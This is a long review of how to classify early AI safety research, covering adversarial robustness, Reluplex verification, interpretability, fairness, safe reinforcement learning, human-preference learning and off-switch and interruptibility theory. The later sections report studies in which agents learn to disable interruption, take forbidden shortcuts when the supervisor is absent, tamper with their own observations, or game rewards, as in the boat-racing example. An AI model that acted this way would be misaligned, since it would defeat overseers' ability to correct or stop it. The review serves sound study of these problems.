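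An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always be able to fool an image classifier, so if such an attack fails, that is a sign of a faulty test. This check is much less useful for language models, because automated attacks on them often fail even when there is no defence and no limit. Proofs of robustness were already difficult to produce for large image data sets, and Schwinn and colleagues expect the size of language models and the complexity of language to make them harder still.

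Adversarial training has lasted better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists more adversarial training, new algorithms and better red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) as ways to make attacks succeed less often. Under the usefulness rule, the early papers should therefore get some credit for a general method and for lessons about testing, but little for most of the particular defences.

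Rando and his co-authors discuss a more optimistic reading, that the problems may look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Newer models also seem harder to attack than older ones, but Rando and his co-authors reply that this is mostly progress against typical attacks and that the worst case has barely improved. They want every paper to state whether it aims to address a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. If papers had done this since 2013, the aim rule would be much easier to apply.

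### How a solver proves something about a network

Testing can't show that a network never fails, because there are too many possible inputs. Katz and his co-authors at Stanford built a program, Reluplex, to prove such guarantees for networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

The rest of such a network is linear, and the simplex method can solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. The ReLUs make the problem difficult because each can be active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a later paper on the same solver, says this growth is what limits the simpler approach. Katz and his co-authors also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists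 would expect every method to be very slow on some networks.

Reluplex works roughly as follows:

1. The user states a property, and the program looks for an input that would violate it.
2. It writes the network as linear equations, with two variables for each ReLU, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out.
3. It solves the linear part while allowing the two variables to disagree for the time being.
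4. It repairs the disagreements one by one. If it has already repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
5. As it works, it narrows the range of values each variable could have, which often settles whether other ReLUs are active without any splitting.

If the program finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it has found an input that breaks the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for all inputs in the stated range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

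The paper's example is a tiny network that adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so for inputs between 0 and 1 the output equals the input. The program must determine whether an input in that range can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. One ReLU must then output 0.5, but the sum going into it is still 0. The program raises that sum to 0.5, which requires x to be 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so the answer is yes, and the program has found it without splitting any ReLU into cases.

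The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers were exploring whether 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in total, could replace a table of advice that took up over 2 gigabytes. Each network takes in five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each has 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated verification tools had only handled networks with about 20 hidden units.

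| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
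| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| If it is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

They proved three more properties of single networks, the slowest taking 50 hours. All the completed checks together took about ten days of computing time. The last violation listed was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table of advice. Simulations had also revealed it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

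Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to prove robustness around particular inputs. For one input, they needed six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the network's advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. *DeepSafe* (2017) also used Reluplex to check robustness, so the two disputed areas overlap. Proving robustness for all inputs at once was possible only on small networks.

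Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and the paper acknowledges that rounding errors mean it cannot fully guarantee its results. Its proofs also cover only the networks' advice and do not show that aircraft following that advice would avoid each other.

### A safety agenda that claimed verification

The aim rule plainly includes Reluplex, which was meant to make a system for preventing mid-air collisions trustworthy. The motive rule excludes it, because the work was motivated by concern about safety-critical systems such as aircraft and cars, and Intel paid for part of it. Going by the funder gives an odd result here too, since Platzer's later verification papers could count because of his FLI grant, but Reluplex would not.

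The 2015 research priorities are the best evidence for the subject rule. Russell and his co-authors divide research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control, and sum up verification as "Did I build the system right?" Their article accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They cite work from 2010 on verifying neural networks and say that much remains to be done. People worried about advanced AI had therefore claimed verification as part of their field two years before Reluplex, although others were already working on it.

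The article also covers unemployment, privacy and who should pay when a self-driving car crashes, so a mention in it is not strong evidence that a topic belongs to AI safety in any narrow sense. But Russell and colleagues list verification again among their long-term priorities, which concern systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. That is a better reason to count verification as a safety topic for the period.

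Under the usefulness rule, verification scores well if the risk is an aircraft collision, but it has contributed little so far for advanced AI. Researchers are still extending the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which have long been used for images. But language models have billions of weights, and nobody knows how to write "never helps anyone do serious harm" as a set of linear constraints.

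### Proofs about networks and proofs about agents

Russell and his co-authors also place a very different kind of proof under verification. A system that modifies or improves itself, perhaps many times, might try to prove that its next version will be reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly establish that a similar system is accurate without becoming inconsistent. On this problem they cite Fallenstein and Soares, whose work at MIRI belongs to agent foundations.

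In the Reluplex paper, Katz and his co-authors proved properties of 45 existing networks. A computer did most of the proving, and anyone who doubted a result could run the network on a suspicious input. Work on self-modifying agents covers any agent that fits a definition, including agents nobody has built. Its results might apply to far more powerful systems, but they can't be checked by running a network. People who complain that early safety researchers proved theorems about imaginary machines are referring to the work on self-modifying agents, and it would be unfair to make the same complaint about Reluplex.

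Neither kind of proof helps if the requirement itself is wrong, a problem that Russell and his co-authors call validity. For example, 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option, but their behaviour was judged acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the rule had not allowed for that. Running the solver on real networks exposed the faulty requirement. Someone who defines an ideal agent has fewer chances to find out that the definition is faulty.

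### What the two areas add to a count

Counting adversarial robustness as safety work would add thousands of papers, most of them probably empirical. But even the founding papers contain some theory. Szegedy and his co-authors showed that a network can magnify a small change in its input by at most the product of the limits for its separate layers. Multiplying the eight limits they give for AlexNet produces about 790,000, which is far too high to rule out adversarial examples. Later researchers proved more, and theoretical work continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). This theory concerns the kinds of model that people were training, so it doesn't support the complaint that researchers ignored machine learning.

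Going by the sizes of Toner and Acharya's clusters, verification would add far fewer papers than adversarial robustness. Many verification papers are hard to sort. Katz and his co-authors proved that their procedure gives correct answers, at least with exact arithmetic, but they had to run it to show that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. If a rater treats every paper with a proof as theoretical, adding verification will make early safety research look more theoretical, even though the verification work involved days of computation on trained networks.

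## Disputed areas: interpretability, fairness and safe reinforcement learning

Interpretability, fairness and safe reinforcement learning are harder to classify than robustness and verification because people worked on them for such different reasons. Some were worried about superintelligence. Others wanted more accurate image classifiers, lending decisions that comply with the law, or factory robots that don't hit people.

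### Looking inside image classifiers

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied what the layers of an image classifier had learned. Each layer contains many detectors that respond to patterns in the previous layer's output. To see what had activated one detector, they set every other value in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to produce an image. One operation keeps only the largest value in each small region and can't be reversed exactly, so they recorded where each of those values had been.

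They found detectors for corners and edges in the second layer, for dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and for whole objects in the fifth. One fifth-layer detector responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common. The reconstructed images showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus then used the method to build a better classifier. They noticed gaps and distortions in what the first two layers of AlexNet detected, so they made its first filters smaller and moved them across the picture in smaller steps. The share of pictures for which the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. They complained that without understanding networks, people could only improve them by trial and error, but they did not mention AI being dangerous.

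In 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published "Feature Visualization", about a related method that starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen detector respond more strongly. This method was also older, since Zeiler and Fergus had discussed a 2009 version and criticised it for needing a carefully chosen starting point. But Olah had co-written "Concrete Problems" the year before, and later led interpretability research at Anthropic.

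Under the motive rule, a rater would exclude the 2013 paper and probably include the 2017 article, although both present pictures of what parts of an image classifier respond to. Without the researchers' names, the rater would have little basis for treating the two differently. Even the names are not conclusive, because Olah's co-authors may have had other motives, and Olah and Mordvintsev had already used a similar method in 2015 for DeepDream, a program best known for filling photographs with dogs' faces. Under Riedel and Deibel's stricter "written anyway" test, the 2017 article is therefore doubtful too.

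The 2013 paper is much more important under the subject rule. Toner and Acharya found that it was by far the most cited paper in their interpretability clusters, with more than twice as many citations as the next. But they left out a cluster of 339 papers on "disentanglement", which means training models whose internal variables correspond to real-world concepts, partly because the researchers often had goals other than interpretability. A strict rater could say that Zeiler and Fergus also had other goals, though they did set out to understand the network.

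Some people had a legal reason to work on interpretability. In 2016 the European Union enacted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Parts of it refer to a right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed someone's data, and people have argued a lot about whether this covers machine learning. Toner and Acharya suggest that even the prospect of a legal duty may have sped up European research, since the EU came a close second to the United States in interpretability papers. This is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because the EU also came second in reward learning, where researchers had no such legal incentive.

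An explainable AI paper written to help a bank comply with GDPR doesn't count as safety work under the motive rule. It does count under the subject rule, unless the list of subjects separates explainable AI from interpretability, as the 2026 conference count does. Under the aim rule, it counts only if the explanation is meant to prevent harm, and not if the explanation is simply owed to the customer.

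One argument for counting all of this work is that an advanced system might behave well only while someone is watching, so safety researchers need ways to look inside it, no matter who invented them or why. The argument against is that Zeiler and Fergus used their method to make a classifier more accurate, and most people who cited them probably wanted the same thing. I think both points are right. The first supports the subject rule, and the second supports the motive rule, which suits the neglect claim better.

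### Fair loans and fair risk scores

Fairness researchers usually make their motives clear. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) begins with anti-discrimination law and two reports from the Obama White House, one of which called for "equal opportunity by design".

Suppose a bank uses a credit score to decide who gets a loan. One simple requirement is demographic parity, under which the bank must approve the same share of applicants from each racial group. Hardt and colleagues objected that the bank could comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. If the groups default at different rates, demographic parity also forbids a perfect predictor of default. They proposed "equal opportunity" instead:

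Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here A is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the bank lends. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default.

They proved that a bank with the best possible unconstrained score can meet either requirement as accurately as anyone could by adjusting how it turns scores into decisions, without retraining anything. They also proved a limit on what such requirements can detect. A score that depends on race and a score that depends only on income can produce identical statistics, so the scores, groups and outcomes alone are not enough to tell them apart.

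Finally, they worked out what each requirement would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003.

| Requirement | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race blind | Use one cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of each group's repayers | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Also approve the same share of each group's defaulters | 80.2% |
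| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) addresses a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. Critics had found that it was more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. For example, if it gave people a 60% risk, about 60% of them were arrested again, whatever their race.

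Kleinberg and colleagues proved that both sides could be right, and that in most cases no tool could satisfy everyone. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will be arrested again get the same average score in each group.
- People who won't be arrested again get the same average score in each group.

The main idea of the proof needs only a little algebra. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two groups who will be arrested again. Let y be the average score of those people and x the average score of everyone else, which the last two conditions require to be the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its rearrest rate, so

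p₁y + (1 − p₁)x = p₁ and p₂y + (1 − p₂)x = p₂

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p₁ − p₂)(y − x) = p₁ − p₂, so either the two rates are equal or y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y − x can equal 1 only if everyone who will be arrested again scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If y is 0.6 and x is 0.2, for instance, both groups must have a rearrest rate of exactly one third. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires the rates to be nearly equal or the predictions to be nearly perfect.

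Including fairness among safety topics as evidence that the field ran experiments also brings in theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not setting out to analyse particular data sets, and Hardt and colleagues spent more of their paper on proofs than on credit scores. Like the proofs about robustness, this theoretical work was about systems that already existed.

Neither paper passes the motive rule. Under the subject rule, the answer depends on which subjects are listed. A list based on "Concrete Problems" would leave fairness out, because that paper names it as a related topic outside its five problems. The paper by Hardt and colleagues easily passes the aim rule. The paper by Kleinberg and colleagues is a less clear case, because they declined to recommend how to handle the trade-offs, and their theorem applies equally to scores that people assign without a computer. I would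 still include it, since it belongs to a research programme that aims to reduce discrimination.

Unfair decisions about bail and credit were among the best-documented harms from automated systems in these years. Under the aim rule, which defines AI safety as preventing harm from AI, it seems odd to leave them out. But the motive rule would exclude someone who studied credit scores because of discrimination law, and the neglect claim was not a criticism of such researchers. If Critch was right to score fairness research so highly, it could count under the usefulness rule even when the relevant risk is extinction.

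### Sorting by conference and by co-author

A rater can avoid some of these arguments by classifying papers by where they appeared. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers come from the proceedings of two conferences, AIES (833) and FAccT (937), since both were founded in 2018. A paper about jailbreaks therefore counts as ethics if it appeared at AIES.

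They couldn't select safety papers by conference, because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety. Instead they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and used the same criteria to add 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. They therefore classified papers as ethics by conference and as safety by a mixture of affiliation and topic.

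One of the two then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Discrimination and exclusion dominated the ethics papers. The most common risks in the safety papers came from poor choices in designing and testing models. Both sets included work on interpretability, but ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a system failed, while safety researchers wanted to prevent the failure.

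Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also report that methods for understanding and reducing bias are missing from the safety papers. This is partly because of how they built the collection, which puts a bias paper published at FAccT in the ethics set even if it is also about safety. The method is also of little use for most of the period the neglect claim covers, because neither of the conferences used for the ethics set existed before 2018. The papers by Hardt and Kleinberg could not have entered that set, and a count for 2014 to 2017 would find no ethics research.

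Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to classify papers as safety or ethics and looked at who wrote papers together. They used a keyword search and a check by a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442: 2,874 with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, compared with about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to side.

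The true divide is probably smaller than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own side. These figures are consistent with the overall 83.1% if every author belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. The labels also come from the same papers as the collaborations, so writing a safety paper together moves both authors towards the safety label and makes some of the agreement automatic.

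Roytburg and Miller describe the connections between safety and ethics as fragile, because 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so a few well-connected people would lie on most of the shortest chains across almost any division of this network. Their better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

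There seems to be a divide between safety and fairness research, at least since 2020. Nobody has measured it in this way for the 2010s, but if it was about as wide then, few of the people accused of neglecting experiments were working on fairness. In that case, leaving fairness out of a test of that accusation would not be very unfair to them.

### Safe reinforcement learning

Work on safe reinforcement learning began before most people who were worried about advanced AI took an interest in it. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel published "Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" in 2012, four years before "Concrete Problems" listed safe exploration as one of its five problems. "A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning", published by Javier García and Fernando Fernández in 2015, divided the area into methods that change what a system tries to maximise, for instance by penalising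 risk, and methods that change how it explores, for instance by giving it advice from a teacher. In much of this literature "risk" means that the reward is unpredictable, so a search for "safe reinforcement learning" will find some papers that have little to do with harm.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, were concerned with physical harm. They give the example of an industrial robot arm that is learning to assemble a product and could injure people nearby. An ordinary reinforcement learning system looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward J(π). They added a cost for unsafe behaviour and a limit d on its expected total:

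maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Some earlier methods led to a policy that respected the limit by the end of training, but a robot can hurt someone before then. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to respect it too, at least approximately. Their method changes the policy in small steps, and uses data from the current policy to estimate whether the next one will stay within the limit. They proved that the cost after a step is at most

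d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the step, γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards and costs count, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices could change the expected cost from any one situation. This guarantee can be extremely loose. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the cost could exceed the limit by 1,400 times ε.

The experiments are therefore important. The team trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Their method kept unsafe behaviour close to the allowed limit in every task, while the main rival method often exceeded it during training. The team also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward when a robot behaved unsafely. With a penalty weight of 1, a four-legged robot ignored the safe zone, and with a weight of 5, it became so cautious that it never learned to earn any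 reward.

The aim rule and the subject rule both include this paper, whether the subject list dates from 2016 or 2026. The motive rule is harder to apply. Achiam and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems", and Abbeel also worked at OpenAI. But they write about factories, and their funding came from a computer security centre supported by the US National Science Foundation, a Berkeley research programme called Deep Drive, and the engineering company Siemens. A rater who judges motive by what they wrote would exclude the paper.

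Stopping a robot from injuring people while it learns is one of the most literal cases of AI safety. A sceptic can object that the method assumes the hardest part is already done, since the programmers in these experiments knew which situations were unsafe and assigned each a cost of 1. People who fear superintelligence expect it to cause harm in ways that nobody thought to list. If the risk is extinction, this objection is a reason to give the paper a low weight under the usefulness rule, but it doesn't affect whether the paper is about safety or aims at it.

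### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses how to tell a system what people want when nobody can write it down, a step that Achiam's team took for granted. The paper connects this difficulty to concerns about AI pursuing the wrong objectives, citing Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems". The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, so both its stated motive and its affiliations satisfy the motive rule.

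Their system did three things at once:

1. A program acted in a game or simulation and learned to maximise a predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better.
3. A neural network learned from these choices to predict the reward.

To connect choices to rewards, they assumed that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

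e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If R₁ is higher by 1, the person should choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The main result was that the program could learn from a small amount of human feedback. People judged less than 1% of its behaviour, which took them between half an hour and five hours per task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a program trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The program beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The robotics and Atari results with real human feedback come from a single run of each task,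 so the exact differences in performance are uncertain. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody had a formula for a good backflip.

One test by Christiano and colleagues bears directly on safety. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predicted reward captured only part of what people wanted. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

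The subject rule and the aim rule both include the paper, the former because "human feedback" was among Toner and Acharya's search terms. The best argument against including it is the method's later commercial use in ChatGPT, and the paper shows why companies would find the method attractive. For an Atari game, the team estimated costs of about $25 for computing and about $36 for 5,000 human judgements at the US minimum wage. The commercial use could lower the paper's score under the usefulness rule, but it isn't evidence of why the team did the work in 2017.

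Riedel and Deibel's "written anyway" test gives a stronger reason to leave the paper off a list based on motive. Researchers with no stated concern about advanced AI had been training systems on human ratings and rankings for years. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work with deep learning. They describe this as part of a recent trend, so another team might well have done it soon afterwards. A rater who applies the test strictly could therefore exclude one of the best-known experiments by people worried about AI.

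## Sorting papers as theoretical, empirical or mixed

People may call a safety paper theoretical because it relies on proof or argument instead of experiment, or because it is about imaginary agents instead of the programs people were training at the time. Papers often fit both descriptions, but Reluplex fits only the first, because its proofs are about 45 existing networks. A rater should therefore record the method and the object of study separately.

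Three methods are enough for most purposes: proof, informal argument and experiment. The object of study can be an idealised agent, which researchers define mathematically without expecting anyone to build it; a learning algorithm, which people can run on many different tasks; or a trained system, such as a particular image classifier. Only papers with experiments on learning algorithms or trained systems count against the neglect claim.

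Applying these labels takes some reading, as six well-known papers from 2016 and 2017 show.

### Proofs about idealised agents

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) took up the problem, from MIRI's 2014 agenda, of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires anyone who is sure of A to be at least as sure of everything that follows from A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

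"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Suppose a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40 cents. A trader can buy both for 70 cents and expect to collect $1, without knowing what the statement means. A "logical inductor" is a reasoner that sets prices so that no trading strategy can make unlimited profits if it risks only a limited amount and a computer can work it out in polynomial time.

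Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard, and that any reasoner that meets it has many other desirable properties. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, such a reasoner will learn to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit is a 7. They offer proofs but no experiments, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". But they also ask whether a simplified version, with simple traders and a limited subject, would work well in practice, which they describe as an untested empirical question.

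Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. It wants whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good the plan is. Let U be the plan's value to the person, and suppose the person allows the plan only if U is at least 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

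Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average according to the robot's beliefs. This is never negative. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 5, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. So Δ is 3.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of U, and waiting can be the worse choice if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

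This paper is theoretical, though someone skimming it could think it was empirical because it has several graphs of how the robot's incentive changes. The graphs plot what the model implies under particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. Nobody trained a learning system to produce them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which is also theoretical, calls those assumptions typically unrealistic and replaces them with a more general theorem, in which the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

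### A theorem about Q-learning, and a test of it

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) also study off switches in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, but they prove results about algorithms that people were already using. They imagine a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it indoors. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay inside, although its designers would rather it fetched boxes.

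They call an algorithm safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ again sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over every action a′ the robot could take next. An interruption changes what the robot does next, but not which action has the highest estimate. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next instead of the best one, so interruptions do affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

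The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the robot can get from any one to any other, and that it tries every action in each of them infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also extended their result to an ideal agent that no computer could run. None of the main contributions they list is an experiment, but they did consider machine learning.

A DeepMind team that included Orseau soon checked the prediction in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). They built small worlds, none larger than 10 by 10 squares, to represent eight safety problems. The agent in each world learns from a visible reward, but the researchers score it with a hidden function that also accounts for safety. In one world, the agent's path goes through a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for good, and a button off the path disables this interruption.

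Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, was indifferent to interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. But this result required Rainbow to learn from the action that actually took place when an interruption overrode the one it had chosen. This is easy to get wrong, and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to get it right.

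In four of the other worlds, both algorithms earned high rewards but scored badly on the hidden function. For instance, they took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent, and in a tomato-watering world they tampered with their own observations instead of watering. They also did badly when the researchers moved a bridge over a lava lake by one square after training. Some ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The paper has no theorems.

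### Proofs with a simulation attached

Before their off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) published a more general model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model is a game between a person who knows what they want and a robot that doesn't, in which both receive the person's reward. They proved that one can find the best pair of strategies by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, which is much easier than the general problem with two. They also proved that performing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it.

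In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if the person makes two staples, the robot will conclude that they strongly prefer staples and make 90, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 in the first step and gains them 4.1 in the second.

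Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested this idea in a simulation of a robot learning its way around a grid. They compared demonstrations that maximised the person's reward with demonstrations designed to teach, using 500 random sets of preferences. The teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. A program played the person, and the robot used an existing method for inferring rewards from behaviour.

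Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. One of their examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. Their main results are theorems:

- Without any assumptions about how rewards go wrong, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent.
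- Even under helpful assumptions, an agent can do almost as badly as possible although it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.
- If at most q situations give false reports, an agent can learn a situation's true reward by observing it from more than 2q situations and taking a majority vote.
- An agent can limit its losses by picking at random from all the situations whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going for the highest.

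The last of these methods is called quantilisation, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed it the year before. If there are S situations, the average loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss. If one situation in 1,000 is false, the loss is at most about 0.06.

The experiments take up about two pages. Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles, with one tile that appeared to give a reward of 1 but was really worth nothing. One, two or four "goal" tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. Q-learning got stuck on the false tile, and its average true reward never exceeded about 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77.

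Neither of these abstracts mentions an experiment, so someone who sorts papers by title and abstract alone would probably call both theoretical. Several large counts used this method to decide which papers were about safety.

### The grid

Combining method and object gives nine cells. A few works from earlier in the story help to fill them.

| | Idealised agent | Learning algorithm | Trained system |
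|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof** | *Logical Induction*; *The Off-Switch Game*; most of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and of Everitt and colleagues; part of Orseau and Armstrong | Orseau and Armstrong on Q-learning and Sarsa | Reluplex |
| **Informal argument** | *Superintelligence* | "Concrete Problems" | Gilmer and colleagues on whether anyone would attack classifiers with tiny changes |
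| **Experiment** | The quantilising agents of Everitt and colleagues | *AI Safety Gridworlds*; the simulation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; learning from human preferences | The first adversarial examples |

People who complain that early safety researchers were too theoretical usually mean the left-hand column. Aaronson's complaint that the field had neither data nor a clear mathematical theory was about the middle row.

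Researchers can run experiments on an idealised agent if its world is small enough. Everitt and colleagues say that their general quantilising agent is for theoretical purposes only. Even their simple version has to visit every situation before it chooses one, which is feasible in a world of 25 tiles but not in a real house.

The object column can also be a matter of judgement. Leike and colleagues drew conclusions about A2C and Rainbow in general rather than about any particular network. They ran each algorithm from 20 random starting points, dropped the worst quarter of the runs and averaged the others. But they trained neural networks, so one could say that they studied trained systems.

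### Five ways to count a mixed paper

The cells show what a paper contains, but a count requires a total for each type. A rater can put mixed papers in a separate column, but anyone who wants to know whether the field neglected experiments will then have to interpret that column. The paper by Everitt and colleagues shows how the answer depends on the classification rule.

The simplest rule is to classify a paper by its main claim. Everitt and colleagues write that their experiments illustrate their theoretical results, so their paper is theoretical. The rule works well when authors make clear which results matter most, but it is harder to apply to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose introduction presents both the proofs and the "empirical confirmation" as results.

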